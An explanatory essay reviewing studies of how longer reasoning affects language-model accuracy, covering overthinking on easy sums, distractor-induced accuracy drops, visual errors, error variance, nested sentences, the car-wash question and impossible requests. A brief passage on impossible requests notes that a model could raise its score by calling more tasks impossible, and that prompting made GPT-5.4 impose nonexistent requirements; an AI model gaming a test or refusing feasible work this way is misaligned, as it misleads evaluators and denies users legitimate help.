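"Overthinking" can mean wasting tokens or making the answer worse, and much of the evidence is about waste. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* that reasoning models used 1,953% more tokens than conventional ones to add 2 and 3. One, QwQ-32B-Preview, solved the sum 13 times in a single reply, twice by converting the numbers to other systems such as binary and Roman numerals. Its first solution was right and took 39 of the reply's 901 tokens.

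The extra solutions reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all. On ASDiv, a set of primary-school word problems, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.9% and 97.1%, while two models without long reasoning scored 95.6% and 96.3%. QwQ wrote more separate solutions for the easier MATH problems than for the harder ones (3.7 versus 3.0), although its total number of tokens rose with difficulty.

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the same models with reasoning on and off in *OptimalThinkingBench*. One of their 1,460 easy questions asks for the length in centimetres of a one-metre steel rod.

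| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning tokens | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 706 | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 1,632 | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 1,588 | 54% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 1,519 | 44% |

Aggarwal and colleagues say that reasoning models often spend hundreds of tokens on easy questions without improving. The gains are small in percentage points, but reasoning removed about half of these models' errors, which matters to anyone who doesn't check the answers to easy questions. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key, because one language model wrote the questions, supplied the answers and did most of the marking.

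Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) measured harm separately in *Thinking Past the Answer* by interrupting models after every step of their reasoning and forcing an answer. They call overthinking "harmful" if the model had the right answer at some point but finished with a wrong one. Qwen3's overthinking was harmful on 22.1% of GPQA questions and 33.3% of problems from the 2025 AIME.

Stopping sooner wouldn't necessarily save those answers. Qwen3 took about 125 steps per GPQA question, so the researchers had about 125 chances to find it on the right one of four options. A model that keeps changing its answer will sometimes be right by luck, and only someone with the answer key would know when to stop it. Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in tests with images the harmful kind was more common on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones. But when Caldarella and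 colleagues stopped models once the answer had stayed the same for two steps, average accuracy on the image tests fell from 66.5% to 63.2%.

Harmful overthinking was also less common on easier tests. It affected 4% to 8% of the diagram questions in AI2D, and the largest losses came on harder mathematical tests.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) also measures length and accuracy separately, in six open models. On average, 41% to 74% of a model's reasoning came after its accuracy had peaked, and accuracy ended 5.6 to 13.4 points below the peak. Some of that drop may be noise, since the peak is the best of many measurements. More wasted reasoning didn't necessarily mean a larger loss of accuracy.

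### An apple, an orange and five distractors

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, set out to build tasks on which more reasoning lowers the score. In the simplest task, the prompt opens with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. The researchers inserted one to five distractors between the statement and the question, either mathematical statements or snippets of Python code. They wrote 2,500 questions with each kind of distractor.

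The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled set-up, they gave Claude and the open models a token budget and told them to use all of it, or turned reasoning off. For OpenAI's models, they used the low, medium and high effort levels. They then compared average accuracy across budgets. In the natural set-up, the prompt didn't mention a budget. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers ranked the five answers by length and compared accuracy at each rank.

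The table shows what happened as reasoning got longer. It includes a set of logic puzzles as well as the counting questions.

| Task | Set-up | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with mathematics | Controlled | Nearly 100% to 85–90% | No clear trend | Near 100% throughout |
| Counting, with mathematics | Natural | Similar fall | 70% to 30% with five distractors | Slight fall |
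| Counting, with code | Controlled | Nearly 100% to about 80% | No clear trend | Rose |
| Counting, with code | Natural | Smaller fall | No clear trend | Mixed |
| Logic puzzles | Controlled | Rose, unevenly | Noisy | Noisy |
| Logic puzzles | Natural | Fell | Fell | Fell |

Claude Opus 4 almost always counted correctly with reasoning off, but at the longest reasoning lengths it got roughly one in ten to one in five of the same questions wrong. Gema and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that models often started with the distractors, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the distractors. The models also tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, which is sensible on most exam questions because they seldom include unneeded facts.

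o3 held up better on the mathematical distractors, perhaps partly because it wrote less. With code in the prompt, its accuracy rose as it reasoned longer, but it still scored below Claude Opus 4, even after Claude's decline.

### Why the two set-ups can disagree

In the controlled set-up, a difference in accuracy is an effect of the budget the researchers set, but in the natural set-up, where nobody set the length, an attempt may be long because it has already gone wrong.

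The most striking result is DeepSeek-R1's fall in accuracy from 70% to 30% in the natural set-up. But its accuracy showed no clear trend when the researchers asked it for more reasoning on the same questions, so the fall is weak evidence that longer reasoning hurt R1. The evidence for Claude Opus 4 is better because its accuracy fell in both set-ups.

A long answer may also be a stronger sign of error in R1 than in other models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that on MATH-500, R1 was right in 44.4% of the longest tenth of its answers, compared with 84.4% for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Those answers are to different questions, though, so some of R1's drop is due to harder problems.

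Results differ most between the set-ups on the logic puzzles, 200 "zebra puzzles" in which the solver uses clues to match people with their attributes on a grid of up to 8 × 8. When the researchers asked for more reasoning, three Claude models and o3-mini improved, and most of the others showed no clear trend. In the natural set-up, longer attempts were less accurate for all nine models.

Gema and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to overthinking when they choose their own length. But the same pattern would appear if attempts that ran into a contradiction took longer. The longest attempts the researchers read were full of second-guessing and hypotheses tested to resolve contradictions, which fits this explanation at least as well. The puzzles aren't easy for people either, so results on them are little evidence about easy questions.

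The controlled set-up has its own weakness, because a model that has finished counting to 2 must still use thousands of tokens and has little left to think about except the distractors. The researchers therefore ran a third version, telling the models they didn't need to use the whole budget. The Claude models still lost accuracy on questions with mathematical distractors, though Claude Opus 4 lost less on those with code. Pressure to use up the budget may have made the problem worse, but it wasn't the only cause.

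### Questions that look harder than they are

Adding distractors doesn't change how hard it is to count an apple and an orange, but the models reasoned longer and made more errors as the number of distractors grew. Gema and colleagues infer that models and people perceive difficulty differently. This is plausible, but they didn't give the questions to people, who can also lose track of a simple question in a cluttered paragraph.

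They suspected that models were reacting to how the question looked, and tested this with 812 questions that imitate famous paradoxes. One says that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. (Google DeepMind once put a question like this on a recruitment page to screen out applicants who used language models.)

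Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate on these questions as their budgets grew. They typically named the paradox first and then applied its usual solution. Adding unrelated distractors tended to make models more accurate, probably because it made the paradox harder to recognise. o3 improved the most. Similarly, o1 often reproduced the original solutions to puzzles that Malek and colleagues had made trivial.

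Another task asked models to predict a student's grade from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Nobody could predict every grade exactly from these facts, so the task tested judgement and was not an easy question. Study time was the best guide, and its correlation with the real grades was 0.73. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study time. As its reasoning budget grew, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. R1's predictions also got worse, but it sometimes gave the student's ID number instead of a grade, and a few such mistakes can greatly increase an average error.

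Worked examples largely fixed the problem. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, all the models predicted more accurately, and longer reasoning no longer made the predictions worse for any model except o3-mini. The models looked for the most similar students among the examples and used those students' grades as a guide.

### How far the finding extends

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to produce a decline, so the results can't show how often it happens in ordinary use. Models stayed accurate with long reasoning on four standard arithmetic tests. One of these, GSM-IC, adds irrelevant information to grade-school problems, so a distractor alone is not enough to cause the decline. Most models were also nearly perfect on the counting questions without reasoning, which left almost no room for improvement.

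*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a retest. The researchers added irrelevant documents, unrelated chat history or misleading passages to 11 existing tests, then ranked five answers to each question by length, as in the natural set-up. Longer answers were less accurate in every case they show with these distractors, but the results were mixed without them. This extends the pattern to realistic tasks, though the study has the same weakness as the natural set-up.

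Distractors also lowered scores on hard questions. With an irrelevant document in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the 2025 AIME fell from 87.7% to 81.3%, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 93.0% to 86.7%.

The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the controlled experiment on a 2026 model. Newer models might behave differently. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that post-training determines how long a model can reason coherently. According to the paper, some models benefit from long reasoning on hard tasks, while others do best with short reasoning at every difficulty.

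*Wrong and More Confident* tests 38 models, including some newer ones, on 60 graduate economics problems, with and without a short irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and those with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Accuracy fell from 66.6% to 49.0% on the quarter of problems that the models had rated easiest, and from 38.1% to 32.0% on the quarter they had rated hardest. The drops differ partly because models never solved many of the hardest problems even without the passage, so accuracy on those problems could not fall. When the analysis left out problems that a model solved less than half the time, the link between its rating and the drop in accuracy was half as strong and no longer statistically clear.

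In this experiment, though, the passage left the number of reasoning tokens almost unchanged, so the models weren't failing because they reasoned longer. Irrelevant text can lead a model to a wrong answer even when it reasons for its usual length, and a reasoning mode offers little protection.

### One budget for easy and hard questions

If the easy questions contain no irrelevant material, giving every question the same large budget mainly costs money. Turning reasoning on raised Claude Sonnet 4's score on Aggarwal and colleagues' hard questions from 32.1% to 58.3%, and its score on the easy ones rose too. If the prompts do contain irrelevant material, the same budget could help on hard questions and do harm on easy ones. On MATH-500, the best budget varied by difficulty level, and with reasoning on, some models got easy Korean exam questions wrong that they had got right without it. Both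 results hint at the same trade-off.

An overall score can hide that trade-off. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) gives an example, though with repeated answers instead of longer reasoning. With 20 answers per question, GPT-5.2 solved 18 of 22 hard problems but got 10 of 78 easy ones wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14 of the hard problems and got 18 of the easy ones wrong, so its overall score fell. "Easy" seems to mean that the model's single answer was right, in which case some of the losses are questions it had first answered correctly by luck.

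Giving each question its own budget would avoid the trade-off, but it requires judging difficulty first, and the questions that longer reasoning spoils are the ones most likely to be misjudged. A counting question with five mathematical distractors looks long and technical, so software that sets budgets by appearance might give it a large one. The models' own difficulty ratings wouldn't reliably help either. In the economics experiment, models rated the problems with the irrelevant passage as slightly easier, if anything, than the same problems without it.

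Aggarwal and colleagues tried several remedies, including special training, prompts and routers that decide whether a question needs reasoning. These often improved results on easy questions but worsened them on hard ones, or the reverse. None of the 33 models they tested did well on both, although their measure for easy questions penalises wasted tokens as well as wrong answers.

Changing the prompt may be simpler than changing the budget. Lee and colleagues found that telling models how to handle distractors didn't reliably help, so removing irrelevant text before asking the question is safer. For predictions like the student grades, a few worked examples can help more than a different budget.

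## Which mismatches remain at any budget?

Extra reasoning helps least when a model goes wrong before it starts to reason, for example because it misreads a picture or never learned a fact. Leading models still fail some simple visual questions at their highest effort settings. On text questions, reasoning removes many errors when the question is long or complicated, but models still overlook unstated requirements and sometimes give different answers to the same easy question.

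### Simple questions about pictures

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people should be able to answer. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers kept an original only if people could solve it without special knowledge, a leading model's failure would seem absurd, and at least one of five models missed it at least once in four tries.

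The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best score under that rule was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the drop comes from random errors adding up over repeated tries, because a model with a 3% random error rate gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

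Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text and symbolic questions. The 73% depends partly on how many questions include pictures, so the weaker effect of reasoning is more informative. Reasoning probably helps less because a model converts a picture into internal values before it begins to write. If those values omit a detail, such as which mugs are steaming, the model still lacks that detail when it reasons for longer.

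*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports how six models, at their highest effort settings, did on 85 visual questions, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. GPT-5.5 did best with nine right answers (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 got three (3.5%). Three people averaged 96.1%. The scores don't show how much the extra effort helped, but a large gap between the models and people remained at the highest settings.

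The choice of tasks must explain much of the difference between 10.6% and 96%. Progress may explain some of it too, since GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than GPT-5.5. Kelly and colleagues picked their questions in May and June 2026 partly because models of the time missed them, and by November the best models rarely missed them. But a question qualified if the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed it just once, so the larger models may already have done well on most of them.

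With tools to inspect a picture, a model can look again instead of only writing more. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives models such tools for 161 questions about scientific images, which are not easy for most people. Models often answered incorrectly even after inspecting the images at length. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same, 60% versus 59%. That comparison can't show whether either model would have done better or worse by looking more.

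Some visual errors also persist across repeated attempts. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), from the AI company Elorian, shows a photograph of library shelves and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered in all three attempts that there was too little space. Elorian picked this example to illustrate its test, so the result is weak evidence of how common such errors are.

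### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a different problem from one that is wrong now and then. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers calculate the share of total error that comes from variance and call it "error-incoherence".

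Suppose two models both score 70% on ten questions with four options each. The figures use squared error, which counts a wrong choice as 2 and a right one as 0.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same wrong answers to the same three questions | 0.60 | 0 | 0% |
| Misses every question 30% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the wrong options | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |

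Asking the second model many times and taking its most common answer would fix nearly all its errors, but doing the same with the first model would not help. The paper's main results use a version of the formula based on the probabilities a model gives each option, but squared error led to similar conclusions.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to most questions from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error on questions they reasoned about for longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers then compared attempts at the same question. On GPQA, variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in attempts of above-median length than in shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

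Setting a larger budget, by contrast, raised accuracy, and it slightly lowered the variance share for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Long reasoning that a model produces on its own is therefore a sign of inconsistency, but asking for more reasoning seems to make most models slightly more consistent. The budget's effect was much smaller than the difference between long and short attempts, so a larger budget does little to fix inconsistency.

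Averaging repeated answers works better against this kind of error. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging ten cut it to about a tenth. Bias stayed the same, and every extra answer requires a full attempt.

Hägele and colleagues ranked the difficulty of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As models got bigger, the share of error due to variance, or inconsistency across repeated attempts, fell on easy questions. It stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. If a model's few remaining errors on easy questions are mostly consistent, asking again won't reveal them.

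The best models in *Humanity's First Exam* seem to make many inconsistent errors, though. The top five scored 100% when a family counted as solved after one success in four tries, so they could solve every family at least some of the time. Artificial Analysis found that late-2026 models could solve similar numbers of its image tasks at least once in three attempts, but the top scorers were far more consistent. Better training therefore seems to have improved consistency, even on questions that weaker models can sometimes solve.

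### Long, tedious tasks

Malek and colleagues tested whether models can keep up simple work for a long time. Besides the logical formulas on which o1's accuracy fell close to chance, they used counting, word problems and travel planning. In one task, a model had to count how often each listed word appeared in a Wikipedia passage. The table shows how often models succeeded with five attempts at each passage. Short passages have at least 50 words and longer ones at least 150.

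| Task | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word, short passage | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Six words, short passage | 100% | 95% | 80% | 75% |
| Six words, longer passage | 95% | 35% | 40% | 30% |
| One letter, longer passage | 100% | 0% | 25% | 15% |

o1 was nearly perfect here, but its accuracy fell below 40% with three or more words and passages of at least 2,000 words. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons at length, yet it did no better than the other two models on the longer passages. A long chain of thought is clearly not enough for this task, and the way developers train a model to use it probably matters a great deal.

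Accumulating errors could explain o1's decline. A model that makes one error in about 2,200 words would finish a 2,000-word passage correctly 40% of the time. To succeed 95% of the time, it could make only one error in about 39,000 words. Checking can lower the error rate, but any model that still makes errors will eventually fail as passages get longer. Most people would lose count too, so it is fairer to compare the model with someone who has time to go through the passage again.

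In the travel tasks, the model received a network of cities with the price of each connection. It had to plan a trip between two of them that visited a set number of cities and stayed within a spending limit. Accuracy usually fell as the number of cities rose. Malek and colleagues attribute the failures partly to accumulated errors and partly to models overlooking details in long prompts. Models also took shortcuts, such as guessing which options they could rule out in a logic question. A larger budget might discourage such shortcuts, but it can't guarantee that a model works through every step.

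Meng and colleagues found that newer models have become much better at long software tasks, so the length at which models start to fail at simple work has probably grown. A model that can run code can also count the words exactly with a short program, however long the passage is.

### Nested sentences

English speakers can put one clause inside another, as in "The cat that the dog chased meowed." With several nested clauses, the sentence becomes very hard to follow, although each relationship in it is simple. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) wrote 360 such sentences with one to six nested clauses. Half describe plausible events, and the rest use the same grammar to describe odd ones, such as a mailman prescribing medicine, so that a model can't guess who did what from general knowledge.

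The easy questions were about who did what, the medium ones about the structure of the sentence, and the hard ones about causes and consequences. The table gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on sentences with six nested clauses.

| Questions | Sentences | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Plausible | 80.9% | 94.6% | 72% |
| Easy | Implausible | 43.0% | 91.9% | 86% |
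| Medium | Plausible | 55.7% | 84.1% | 64% |
| Medium | Implausible | 57.4% | 71.0% | 32% |
| Hard | Plausible | 18.0% | 58.8% | 50% |
| Hard | Implausible | 15.6% | 60.8% | 54% |

On easy questions, reasoning cut Claude's gap between plausible and implausible sentences from 38 points to 3. Claude apparently stopped relying on what usually happens and worked out the grammar instead. DeepSeek and Gemini gained more on the plausible sentences, so reasoning didn't narrow the gap for every model.

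Claude still missed about 40% of the hard questions, but the nesting can't be the only reason. Even with a single nested clause and reasoning on, it missed 27% of the hard questions about plausible sentences. Some of these questions are odd. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", for example, the expected answer to what followed from the dog's involvement is "none".

Reasoning also lowered some scores on the simplest sentences. On medium questions about implausible sentences with one nested clause, Claude's score fell from 95.0% to 82.5%. In one published example, Claude and DeepSeek correctly counted four entities in a sentence, then dropped that answer over whether a legal case should count as an entity.

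These sentences are a poor example of a score-difficulty mismatch, because people struggle with them too. Madhusudan and colleagues gave eight sentences to 24 volunteers. On the plausible ones, the volunteers scored 83% with one nested clause, 39% with three and 72% with four. Each figure comes from only 18 answers, which may explain the odd rise from three clauses to four. With reasoning on, Claude averaged 86% on plausible sentences with three nested clauses, so it probably did better than most people would.

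### Should you walk to the car wash?

In February 2026, a much easier question spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? Many models recommended walking, even though the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which only five of 53 models answered correctly every time.

"Drive" isn't proof that a model has thought about the car, because it may simply favour driving. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit. If the same person walks or drives to the car wash to buy a gift card, for example, walking is the sensible choice. They call a model selective if its answer changes when the requirement disappears:

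selectivity = P(meets the requirement, when it applies) − P(same choice, when it doesn't)

A model that always answers "drive" gets the original question right but has a selectivity of zero. The table shows five of the ten models at their default reasoning setting.

| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
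| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

Most models were less selective than the raters, mainly because they applied requirements that no longer held. The human figure is somewhat too high because the researchers kept only the questions on which raters largely agreed. Models still did worst when some object had to be at the destination, meeting that kind of requirement 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds. GPT-5.4 met it only 47% of the time.

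Telling models to think step by step barely affected their selectivity, which changed by between −0.013 and +0.009 in the four models that Li and colleagues tested this way. This is weak evidence about budgets, because at least some of these models reason by default and the instruction may not have lengthened their reasoning much.

A separate experiment shows how the error can arise before any reasoning. Researchers measured whether seven open models preferred "walk" or "drive" before the models wrote anything. Six preferred walking to the car wash at 100 metres and switched to driving only at some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving, but it only mildly preferred walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away. In all seven models, the need to bring the car shifted the preference but did not override the effect of distance.

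### Noticing the problem and carrying on

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from 1,145 impossible requests, such as igniting a lighter 50 metres under water. Each request includes numbers that can lead a model to calculate an answer. Claude Opus 4.7 did best but avoided this trap only 54.8% of the time. The researchers had revised and selected the requests to make a strong reasoning model fail, so the result doesn't show how common such failures are in everyday use.

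The models often had the knowledge they needed. GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem but complied anyway in 44% of cases, and avoided the trap in 27%. When Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact directly, without the original request, the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. In these errors, the model fails to act on a fact it already has, and a longer calculation with the numbers in the request won't fix that.

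DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most selective model in the paired test but came third from bottom here, with 14.4%. The format probably explains much of the difference. Li and colleagues offered two labelled options, whereas these requests ask for a plan or a calculation. Refusing to provide one departs further from what the user wants.

Wu and colleagues gave two models instructions to check first whether a task was possible, which substantially raised both models' scores. Surprisingly, an instruction that forced the model to write out a verdict before continuing helped least. But none of the tasks was possible, so a model could improve its score just by calling more tasks impossible, whether or not they were. The paired questions can detect this. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first, its answers hardly changed where a requirement applied, but it more often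 imposed requirements that didn't exist.

The text around a question can affect accuracy more than any of these factors. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 20 trials with one set of structured instructions. When two longer prompts included the same instructions, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one prompt and six of 20 with the other.

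Newer versions have improved unevenly. On the impossible requests, Claude Opus's score rose from 44.5% in version 4.6 to 54.8% in 4.7, and GPT's rose from 41.2% in 5.4 to 45.5% in 5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lower than the older DeepSeek-R1, which avoided 23.8% of the traps.

### Facts the model doesn't have

Reasoning can combine facts that a model has learned, but it can't create a missing one. Suppose a question asks in which of five villages an obscure painter was born, and the model has learned nothing about the painter. It has a 20% chance of guessing correctly, whether it writes 100 tokens or 100,000. If it instead knows that two of the villages didn't exist in the painter's lifetime, it can rule them out and raise its chance to 33%. Its average score on such multiple-choice questions would improve, even though it still wouldn't know where the painter was born.

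A larger budget can therefore bring modest gains on knowledge questions, especially when a model has to connect several facts. Once the model has used the relevant facts it learned in training, further reasoning doesn't help, which is consistent with the flat scores on expert medical questions between low and high effort. To get a missing fact, the model needs further training or access to a source such as a search engine.

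When neither is available, the best answer is "I don't know". Many tests discourage that answer by scoring it zero, the same as a wrong answer. On such a test, guessing among the five villages earns 0.2 points on average. If a wrong answer lost one point, the guess would average −0.6 points, and declining would be better. Training a model with this penalty gives it an incentive to decline that a larger budget alone doesn't provide.

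It is much less clear whether a larger budget makes a model more or less likely to decline to answer. With more reasoning, a model may detect contradictions between its candidate answers, but it also has more opportunity to produce arguments for one of them. The o1 models' slow but wrong answers to very hard questions show that long reasoning doesn't guarantee caution, but they don't show what the same models would have done with less reasoning.

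Blank answers are a poor measure of caution. GPT-5.6 left some Dutch word puzzles blank at max effort, mostly because it ran out of tokens. Counting those blanks as admissions of ignorance would wrongly suggest that the larger budget made the model more careful. A proper test would give one model the same questions at several budgets and count only explicit refusals to guess. It would also need to include questions the model can answer, because a model that declines every question makes no errors but is useless.
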